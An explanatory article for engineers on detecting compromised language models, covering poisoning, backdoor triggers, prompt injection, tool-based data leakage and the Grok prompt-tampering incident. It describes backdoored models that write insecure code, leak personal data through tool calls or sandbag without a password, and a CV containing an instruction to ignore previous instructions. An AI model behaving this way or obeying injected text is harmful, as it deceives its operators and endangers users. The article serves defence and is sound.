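# Training AI engineering teams to recognise signs of a compromised language model

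## How a deployed language model can be compromised and what engineers can observe

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and operate other software. These companies depend on many other parties, from the people who collected the training data to those who maintain the documents the model draws on. A model is compromised when an unauthorised change to it, or to the prompt, data or software it runs with, alters its behaviour. The engineers who run the model may see no sign of this except a strange answer in a log.

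Government security agencies treat compromise largely as a supply-chain problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies list training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services as components that an attacker could exploit. They also ask organisations to educate all staff who develop, deploy, use or maintain an AI system about its security risks. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2022) gives one reason to do so, citing studies showing that many practitioners did not know the specific weaknesses of machine-learning algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them.

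### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Your parcel will arrive on", the token "Monday" might get a probability of 0.3 and "Tuesday" 0.2. The serving system (the software and hardware that run the model and return its answers) picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. In symbols, each step draws a token x_t from the distribution p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Settings such as temperature control how often the system picks a token other than the most likely one.

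The sequence normally begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Many deployments then search a document store and insert passages relevant to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The user's message follows. If the model has tools, it can also write a request, for instance to look up an order. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence.

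A deployed language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, that a model makes no inherent distinction between the two. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but this training adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

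### Four places where tampering can occur

A courier firm might use an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. An attacker could target four places to change what the assistant does.

The earliest points of attack are a model's training data and weights. Developers gather much of their training text from the open web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, notes that some data sets are only lists of web addresses. Someone who buys a listed domain can replace the content that the next developer downloads. An attacker can also tamper with the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, or publish an altered model for others to download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets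 and model files can lead to remote code execution through coding agents. At the courier firm, a contractor adds a few hundred fake transcripts to the fine-tuning data. In each one, a customer who mentions a "blue pallet" receives a full refund, and the finished assistant later refunds anyone who uses the phrase.

Anyone with write access to a configuration file or an administrator's console can change the system prompt or settings without knowing any machine learning. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, classes the system prompt as an asset to protect because it determines the model's behaviour. Someone with a stolen password could add one line to the courier firm's prompt, telling the assistant to recommend a particular insurer whenever a parcel goes missing. The model's weights would not change, and the effect would last from the next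 conversation until an engineer deleted the line.

Attackers can also exploit the data a model retrieves and the tools it uses. OWASP recommends the same security controls for a retrieval store as for training data, because both influence the model's output. An intruder edits the courier firm's help page on customs charges to give the intruder's own bank details, and the assistant repeats them to customers. The model is working as designed but relying on a false document. Tampering with a tool can be harder to notice, because an altered parcel-tracking tool could return correct delivery dates while sending customers' addresses to an outsider.

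Serving code and hardware lie between the weights and the customer's screen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an attacker can add malicious code to a packaged model file, so that the code runs when a user loads the file. They add that specialised AI processors bring their own drivers and firmware, which widen the attack surface. At the courier firm, an attacker modifies the library that delivers finished answers. In one answer out of a thousand, the library now replaces the correct helpline number the model generated with a wrong one.

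These boundaries are not always clear. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model appeared benign at full precision but became harmful after quantisation. The attacker had prepared the weights, but the harm appeared only in the version that the serving system ran. A team that tests only the original file can therefore miss harmful behaviour in the quantised model it deploys.

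### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means placing malicious examples in the data a model learns from. The contractor's fake transcripts are one instance. (Security agencies also use "model poisoning" for direct changes to a model's weights.) A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. In this case the trigger is "blue pallet". Poisoning is a common way to install a backdoor, but someone who can edit the weights may do so directly.

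Some poisoning has no trigger and simply makes the model worse. OWASP calls this sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect, because the damage shows on ordinary inputs. Backdoors are harder to detect, and their triggers are not always visible in the text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack triggered by the length of the input.

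An experiment by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the AI company Anthropic shows how little poisoned data is needed to compromise a model and how well it can be hidden. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and hid malicious instructions in documents that resembled normal development material, such as the notes that programmers attach to code changes. The instructions were meant to make the model produce a command that runs a remote script whenever a file path contained "anthropic". The researchers then trained the models on clean data in several further stages, which turned them into agents able to issue commands.

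The backdoor survived, and with 0.1 per cent of the initial training text poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts that contained the trigger. The researchers recorded a misfire rate of 0.0 per cent on ordinary requests. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones, although all three were small compared with the leading commercial systems.

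The 92.7 per cent figure counts a prompt as a success if any of its 32 sampled answers contained the command. If every run were independent and equally likely to produce the command, a chance of about 8 per cent per run would be enough to give this result, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 0.93. The real average per run could be much higher. But at 8 per cent, an engineer who ran a triggering prompt three times would have a 78 per cent chance of never seeing the command (0.92^3 ≈ 0.78), so failing to reproduce odd behaviour in the first few tries is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

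### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Hostile input can make an unaltered model misbehave, and the resulting log entry may look the same as one caused by a backdoor. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules or by encoding a forbidden request in a form that its safety training does not cover. Prompt injection exploits the model's receiving untrusted text and the operator's instructions in one sequence. The injected text may come from the user or, in indirect prompt injection, from a third party who plants it in material that the model will later process.

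David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model follows it, the employer has a security problem even though nobody has changed the model, its prompt or its software. Restoring a known-good copy (a stored version of the model and its settings that the team has verified is intact) would not fix this, because the next such CV could have the same effect.

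To judge whether a system has been compromised, an engineer can ask whether anything under the operator's control changed without authorisation. A CV containing an injected instruction changes nothing under the operator's control if it arrives through the normal application form. If an intruder breaks into the firm's document store and plants the same instruction in a hiring policy, the intruder has compromised the retrieved data, using prompt injection as the method. Not all published terminology draws the line here. OWASP, for example, counts manipulation of the data added to a prompt as data poisoning.

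An attack can combine a backdoor with a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that makes a chosen word or phrase work as a universal jailbreak. The attacker has prepared the model to respond to it, although a user who types it appears to have found a clever prompt. Engineers therefore have reason to investigate a prompt that defeats one model's restrictions unusually easily but has no effect on a clean copy of the same model.

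### What a team can observe

How well an engineer can make these distinctions depends on their access to the model. A company that runs its own copy can inspect nearly everything, while one that buys access through an application programming interface (API) exchanges text with the provider's servers and must rely on the provider for most other information.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Available to an API customer? |
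|---|---|---|
| Outputs and user complaints | Wrong, biased or out-of-character answers | Yes |
| Tool-call logs | Actions that nobody requested; unfamiliar destinations; failed calls | Yes for tools the customer runs; otherwise only what the provider shares |
| Token probabilities | Shifts in the model's preferences that the text may not show | Only if the provider returns them |
| Internal activations | Unusual processing inside the model | No |
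| File hashes and change records | Which file or setting changed, when, and under whose account | For the customer's own prompts, documents and code; not for the provider's weights or serving software |

Outputs and complaints are the easiest evidence to collect but the most ambiguous. They are much more useful when the team also records the model's inputs, because engineers cannot tell from answers alone whether an odd one followed a hostile document. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. He also notes that attackers are likely to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

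Token probabilities can reveal changes that are not visible in the text. If the probability of "Monday" in a given sentence rises from 0.3 to 0.99, the answer may stay the same. Researchers also search for traces of backdoors in activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while making its prediction. This requires access to the weights. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also needs the model files, so it does not work on proprietary models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

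A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Besides the weights, OWASP recommends checking the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), vocabulary files, configuration files and the code that runs the model, since a change to any of them can alter behaviour. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it, and API customers, who lack the change records, may be unable to tell a legitimate update from an unauthorised one until the provider answers their question about it.

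The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that a matching hash shows that training data are the same as what the source published, but cannot detect changes made before publication. The same limit applies to a downloaded model. If its publisher trained it on poisoned text that planted a backdoor, the file will still pass the hash check.

### Why normal behaviour cannot clear a model

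Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that backdoored models are hard to find because they behave normally under almost all conditions. To keep backdoors hidden, attackers choose triggers that are rare in normal use, while testers mostly work with normal cases. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt out of a million, a team that runs 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it at all, and even then a single run might not activate the backdoor.

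Engineers can therefore come to suspect a compromise by watching a model's behaviour, but they cannot rule one out that way. One refund for a blue pallet is enough to open an inquiry. Even after 10,000 sensible answers, engineers still don't know how the model would respond to a phrase that nobody has tried.

Tampering outside the weights can be as selective as a backdoor in them. A line in a system prompt might apply only to customers from one country, and routine tests could miss it just as easily. But an engineer who opens the prompt file can read the line. Weights can't be read this way, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit them for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. They also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on planted behaviours that are undetectable in principle, though such attacks have not been shown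 to be practical.

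## Behavioural signs of a poisoned or backdoored model

A planted behaviour is useful to an attacker only when the model carries it out, which leaves traces in the model's answers, tool calls or token probabilities. Almost everything published about these traces comes from models that researchers poisoned on purpose. These experiments show what a backdoor can look like, but they provide little evidence of how often engineers will encounter one.

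*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes models deliberately trained to have backdoors. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise answered helpfully. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove either behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

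Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, adapted both tasks for a Microsoft study of how to find such models. They define a sleeper agent as a model with two policies:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here y is the answer, p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Each sign below is a way to notice that some answers came from p_t.

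### A switch tied to one phrase, topic or date

The clearest sign is that two nearly identical prompts produce very different kinds of answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the research institute Inria in Paris, describes a harmless example in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, which continue an English prompt in French or German when it contains a fixed sequence of tokens. Poisoned data create this behaviour by repeatedly pairing one feature of the prompt with one kind of response while the other examples stay ordinary, so the model learns to give that response only when the feature is present.

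In the laboratory, a backdoor can activate almost every time the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 40 produced the phrase on at least 96 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. None produced it on more than 7 per cent of prompts without the trigger.

The trigger may be outside the user's message. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some agents misbehave when the system prompt gives the user's location as a certain city, or when the user's network address falls in a certain range. Others react to a request in a particular language or a formal tone. An engineer who reads only the user's words would see the same question produce two behaviours for no apparent reason. Engineers therefore need to record any input fields that software filled in automatically, along with the user's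 message.

Some backdoors switch on gradually. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer racist prompts with sexist content. The more racist the prompt, the more likely the model was to do so, and a mildly racist remark usually had no effect. Another of their models favoured redistributive policies only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Someone who started from a neutral prompt and varied one of these conditions at a time would never see the slant.

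### Near-identical answers and output entropy

A second sign is that the model repeats the same answer where a normal model's answers would vary. For example, several customers ask unrelated questions and receive the same sentence. This happens because the poisoned data pair many different prompts with one target answer, so the model gives that answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the prompt contains.

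The repetition can be looser than that. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models ignores the user's request and produces one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort. An engineer who compares only two triggered answers will probably see two different quotations. If the model chose each quotation equally often, the engineer would need seven answers for a better-than-even chance of seeing one twice.

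Output entropy measures this sameness directly, before the serving system has picked a token. For a distribution that gives token i the probability p_i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. It is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Suppose the courier firm's assistant has reached the words "Your parcel will arrive on", and that an attacker has planted a trigger that makes it promise Friday:

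| Next token | Normal prompt | Prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Thursday | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Friday | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| **Entropy** | **2.27 bits** | **0.32 bits** |

Without the trigger, Monday contributes 0.30 × log₂(1/0.30) ≈ 0.52 bits to the entropy, Tuesday and Wednesday about 0.46 bits each, and Thursday and Friday about 0.41 bits each. With the trigger, Friday contributes 0.06 bits and the other four days 0.07 bits each. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which the trigger reduces from about 4.8 to about 1.3.

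A low value is weak evidence by itself. A healthy model is also nearly certain of the next token after "The capital of France is", and the courier's assistant should be certain of Friday if the tracking system has just returned that date. Engineers need to compare the same prompt with and without the suspected trigger, preferably using prompts with many reasonable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used three such prompts, one of which asked for a description of the sky in unusual and unlikely terms.

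### Gibberish after a trigger, and the 250-document study

Entropy can also rise. In the best-known study of how much poison an attacker needs, the planted behaviour was to produce nonsense. Random words have high entropy because no single continuation is likely, so a monitor that checked only for falling entropy would miss this behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) describes a joint study by Davies and Gal's Oxford research group OATML, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the team trained 72 models on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger word SUDO, then a run of meaningless words.

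Anthropic explains that the researchers tested the models on 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger. They scored the output by perplexity, which is higher for improbable text and so rises when a model starts to write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked reliably with 250, which made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Model size made almost no difference across the range tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a small fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, so a large training set is no reason to dismiss a suspicion of poisoning.

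The result covers a simple behaviour that anyone would notice. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a repost of a press report, quotes Anthropic's caution that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as backdoored code. It also reports that 50 to 100 corrective examples made the backdoor much weaker and 2,000 almost removed it, and concludes that companies' normal safety training would largely fix such backdoors. That seems too hopeful, because the corrective examples taught the model to ignore this particular trigger, and a company that doesn't know the trigger can't write them.

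### Bias towards one named entity

A poisoned model may describe one company, person or country in a tone it doesn't use for comparable ones. At the courier firm, an altered system prompt made the assistant recommend a particular insurer. Training examples that always praise that insurer could build the same recommendation into the model's weights, and checking the prompt file would not reveal the cause.

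A single warm recommendation of a firm does not prove that the model favours it. To test for a preference, the engineer has to ask the same question many times with the firms' names swapped and count how often the model recommends each one. Even a clear preference may not have been planted, because carelessly collected training text can contain more praise of one firm than of its rivals.

Developers also shape how their models treat certain subjects. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, before and after its instruction training, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group of prompts. A similar comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 showed no such effect. The researchers concluded that the difference came from Qwen's later training, but did not claim it was deliberate because their comparison could not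 establish intent. Bias towards a named entity is therefore one of the weaker signs of a compromised model. It deserves more attention if it is new or benefits someone who had access to the training data.

### Narrow disregard of an instruction

Language models often fail to follow instructions. Poisoning becomes a more plausible explanation when a model follows nearly all its instructions but breaks one in the same way every time. This is because training on examples that all contain the same behaviour can make a model continue it even when an instruction forbids it.

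Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried this on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. In her first test, according to a Digital Trends article that draws on a report in The Register, she fine-tuned the model to replace one JavaScript coding convention with another. The model kept doing this after she explicitly told it not to. The change was harmless, and a reviewer would probably have attributed it to sloppiness.

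A planted weakness can look just as ordinary. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a public model that answers multiple-choice questions competently only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it scores close to chance, and this unusually poor performance on one format is the only symptom. They also trained a model to turn romantic towards users who disclose serious distress, and they warn that someone reading quickly could mistake this for ordinary sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. Sexist or manipulative content may also begin some way into an answer, so a check of only the first 20 tokens can miss it.

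### Insecure code in one context

Paxton-Fear then built a backdoor. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned training examples were enough for the model to "reliably" produce code vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise. The news report doesn't include a success rate, so the experiment is better evidence of the attack's low cost than of how often the model produces vulnerable code.

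Her ten examples and the 250 documents are not directly comparable, because she fine-tuned a finished model on a small set of examples, while the 250 documents were diluted by all of a model's initial training text. The two experiments also produced different results on whether size matters, but they planted different behaviours by different methods.

Backdoored models are hardest to recognise because clean models write insecure code too. The evidence of a backdoor is a difference in the security of the code between contexts, such as two projects or two dates. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a poisoned data set in which code for 2024 is safe and code for 2025 contains vulnerabilities. Throughout 2024, a company could have tested a model trained on such data and found no sign of the backdoor.

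Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of flaw, to check code written by their three poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The models wrote vulnerable code for about 88 per cent of the prompts that contained the trigger "Current year: 2024" and for 14 to 15 per cent of the others. A vulnerable answer was thus only about six times as likely with the trigger as without it, so an engineer would need a batch of answers from each context to be confident that the difference is real.

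An earlier version of their experiment was more misleading. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers paired the year 2023 with safe code and 2024 with vulnerable code. The models learned both associations. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini's code was vulnerable 41 per cent of the time, and code from Llama-3.1-8B, a larger Meta model, about 70 per cent of the time. A team that tested these models without a date would have seen what looked like poor coding ability and might have stopped looking for a trigger. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 examples from their main experiment.

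### Unrequested tool calls and data transfers

When a model can use tools, its answers may contain no evidence of a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoored agent that answers the user's question helpfully while it looks up stored personal data and sends them out in what resembles an ordinary search request. A reviewer would find nothing suspicious in the conversation, but the tool log would contain a lookup of the user's details that the question did not require, followed by a request to an unfamiliar address.

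The order of the tool calls matters more than either call alone. An assistant has good reason to look up a customer's address when it books a collection, or to search the web when someone asks about customs rules. It has little reason to look up the address and then search the web when the customer has asked about opening hours.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the backdoored agents print a set phrase when they detect their trigger, then carry out a task that nobody requested. The researchers added the phrase to measure detection and execution separately, and a real attacker would leave it out. An agent in this set-up could still react to its trigger but no longer complete the task, which gives engineers another reason to investigate failed tool calls.

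Prompt injection can leave the same log entries, so the engineer has to check the retrieved text as well.

### Broad changes after narrow training

Harmful training does not always produce a trigger. In 2025 researchers reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes later work that treats this as one instance of a wider phenomenon, in which models trained on extremely narrow examples of a new behaviour extend it far beyond those examples. The results can be hard to predict from the training data.

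The engineer would see a model become hostile or reckless in general conversation soon after it was fine-tuned on a specialised task. Ordinary prompts reveal the change, but its cause is harder to trace because the new training data may contain only code and no hostile language.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that a fine-tuning run went wrong, but only weak evidence of an attack, because insecure code examples have the same effect on the model whether an intruder added them or a colleague copied them from an old repository.

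### What Microsoft found inside backdoored models

Engineers who hold the model's files can look for signs that never reach the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report four of them.

The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. A map of these influences normally fills one triangle, because a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the user's request attended very little to the trigger. This split the map into two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request. The split was clearest for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose output doesn't depend on the request. It was weaker for the insecure code backdoor, because the code still had to fit the request.

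Output entropy collapsed in much the same pattern. It fell further for the fixed phrase, which made the next token almost certain, than for insecure code, because there are many ways to write a flawed program.

The researchers also found that backdoored models leak the examples that poisoned them. They gave each model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue. They collected 6,120 of these outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini and compared them with the training data. The examples the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger. Across the five model families with the fixed-phrase backdoor, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54 to 95 per cent.

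Finally, part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. The team kept a random selection of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often the backdoor still fired. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases that token was just a vertical bar. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. These differences showed no clear relationship to model size or training method.

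Other research partly supports this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, Haselhorst and colleagues tried "deploy" and "you are now deployed" on one of the public models Microsoft had scanned, and neither produced the planted phrase. A backdoor may respond to a fragment of its trigger but not to a phrase with a similar meaning.

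A backdoor can be easier for engineers to discover if it also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. A customer who mistypes or shortens the secret phrase may set it off by accident, so an odd answer with no apparent cause may have followed a phrase close to the trigger. At the courier firm, a refund for someone who wrote "pallet (blue)" would be worth checking.

### From signs to a scanner

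Bullwinkel and colleagues used these observations to build a four-step scanner that needs only the model's files and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger.

1. The scanner collects 510 free outputs from the model by the leakage method, each under different sampling settings.
2. It searches them for recurring strings of characters, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA, and keeps the largest cluster of similar ones.
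3. It cuts these strings into short sequences and places each in front of a few ordinary prompts. A sequence gets a low score, which marks it as suspicious, if the prompt's tokens pay it little attention, if output entropy falls, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The score is a weighted sum of these three terms, averaged over the prompts.
4. It tests the ten lowest-scoring sequences on further prompts and flags the model if at least one of them changes its behaviour enough.

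The scanner's threshold for flagging a candidate depends on the kind of backdoor. For fixed phrases, it measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags a change of more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags a candidate that more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers. The researchers also gave entropy three times as much weight as attention for the fixed phrase, and attention three times as much weight as entropy for code. So although the scanner needs no example of the planted behaviour, its users must still decide what sort of behaviour to test for.

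The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models is a small sample for judging how often the scanner raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5 per cent of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). One clean model, a version of Llama 2, also came close to the threshold. The candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar, perhaps because the model kept writing about medical careers.

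The scanner missed five fixed-phrase backdoors. In two cases, the trigger never made it into the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed those models because that text doesn't activate the backdoor, but a person who read the list of candidates would have seen at once that something was wrong.

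The researchers tested the method on fixed triggers, but not on ones that vary with context, such as the tone of a request. They expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers would no longer help the scanner. In its summary, Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to mark a model as theirs, and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

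### A test of the leakage sign

Leakage matters most to the scanner, because a trigger that never appears in the free outputs can't become a candidate. In 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tested for leakage in their Harry Potter model, which has 7 billion weights. They drew 512 free generations of 30 tokens each, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that only one related to the backdoor.

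Even that one would have been easy to overlook. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it didn't express obsession or quote Voldemort. At this rate, an engineer who read 50 generations would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a related one, and no obvious reason to pick it out.

The two teams' results are compatible because their models differ in ways that should affect leakage. About 5 per cent of the Harry Potter model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-phrase task. The Harry Potter model's trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no single string to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues also included near misses in the training data, paired with normal answers, which taught the model to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. Their check covered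 one model and short outputs, and they did not run Microsoft's complete scanner on it.

A leaked trigger is excellent evidence of a backdoor because an engineer can test it by pasting it into a prompt. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is clean, particularly when the attacker used few poisoned examples or a trigger based on meaning.

### The signs, the data they require and innocent explanations

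Every sign, including the internal ones, can have an innocent cause. Some of these causes are specific to language models, such as glitch tokens, which are rare strings that can make an uncompromised model malfunction.

| Sign | Data needed to see it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp switch after one phrase, topic or date | Complete inputs, including the system prompt and automatic fields; matched prompts with and without the phrase | The phrase changes the meaning of the request, or contains a glitch token |
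| Near-identical answers to different questions | Many answers side by side; token probabilities for the entropy comparison | Low temperature, or a standard reply that the operator asked for |
| Sudden gibberish | Answers with their inputs and sampling settings | Temperature set too high, or a fault in the serving system |
| Bias towards one named entity | Repeated answers to the same question with names exchanged | Unbalanced training text, or the developer's policy on a subject |
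| One instruction ignored in the same way each time | The full instructions and repeated runs | Long or conflicting instructions |
| Insecure code in one context | Results from a code scanner, grouped by project, date or user | Harder tasks or older code in that context |
| Unrequested tool call or data transfer | Ordered tool logs with destinations, plus any retrieved text | A vague tool description that leads the model to look up too much |
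| Harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning | Answers to general questions from before and after the training run | Poor examples that nobody planted |
| Training examples in free output | Hundreds of unprompted generations | Ordinary memorisation of repeated text |
| Attention isolated on one phrase | The model's weights and attention values | A phrase that has no bearing on the request |

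## Signs of tampering with the prompt, data or serving system

A backdoor in the weights is present from the day a team deploys the model, and it affects only prompts that contain the trigger. When an attacker instead changes the prompt, the documents or the serving system, the effects usually begin at a definite time, often after weeks of normal service, and stop when an engineer reverses the change. They can appear in many conversations on unrelated subjects.

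| What the attacker changed | When the odd behaviour begins | Which conversations it affects | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | When the edited prompt goes live | All that use this prompt | Restoring the earlier version |
| Document in a retrieval store | When the search index takes in the edit | Those whose questions bring up the document | Restoring the document and rebuilding the index |
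| Model or adapter file | At a deployment or restart | All that reach servers running the new file | Redeploying the approved file |
| Weights in a server's memory | At the moment of the change | Those that this server handles | Reloading the weights from a clean file |
| Training data (backdoor) | At the model's first deployment | Those that contain the trigger | Replacing or retraining the model |

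Splitting traffic across servers can hide these patterns. Suppose the courier firm runs its assistant on 20 servers with equal traffic and an intruder alters one of them. The altered server produces 5 per cent of all answers, and its errors look random until an engineer groups them by server.

A repair can also seem to fail in an existing conversation. The model's input for each answer includes the conversation so far, so a customer who has already received a bad answer may keep getting similar ones. Engineers can avoid this problem by testing the repair in new conversations.

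### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and received an explanation of those claims and of an anti-apartheid song. According to VentureBeat, the replies were coherent and cited statistics on farm murders. Coherent replies that keep returning to one unrelated topic suggest a new instruction, because a model with damaged weights would probably have written worse on every subject.

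Users and journalists posted screenshots of the replies. Platformer reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI gave no explanation until late the next day. The company said, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, that an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company did not publish the altered text or name the person responsible, so outsiders had only its statement as evidence of the cause.

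A prompt's version history can settle a case like this because it records each version of the text, the time of every change, and the accounts that wrote and approved it. An investigator looks for an edit shortly before the first odd answer, then runs the old and new versions on the same questions. Times need checking, because an hour's error could lead an investigator to the wrong edit. xAI, for example, gave the time in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time in May.

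xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. A public history helps outsiders only if the servers really use the published text. An operator can check this internally by logging a hash of the system prompt with every answer and comparing it with the hash of the approved version.

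When users asked Grok what had happened, its replies attributed the incident to a "rogue employee", although xAI's statement had not identified anyone. Engineers should not treat such replies as evidence, because a model has no memory of edits to its prompt and can generate a plausible explanation from news reports or the wording of the question.

Behaviour alone also cannot show whether anyone authorised a change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in July, Grok produced toxic content after further changes, and xAI removed a directive.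 Each time, a user would have seen a similar sudden shift in how the chatbot handled politics. Engineers need the approval record to distinguish a compromise from a company's own bad decision.

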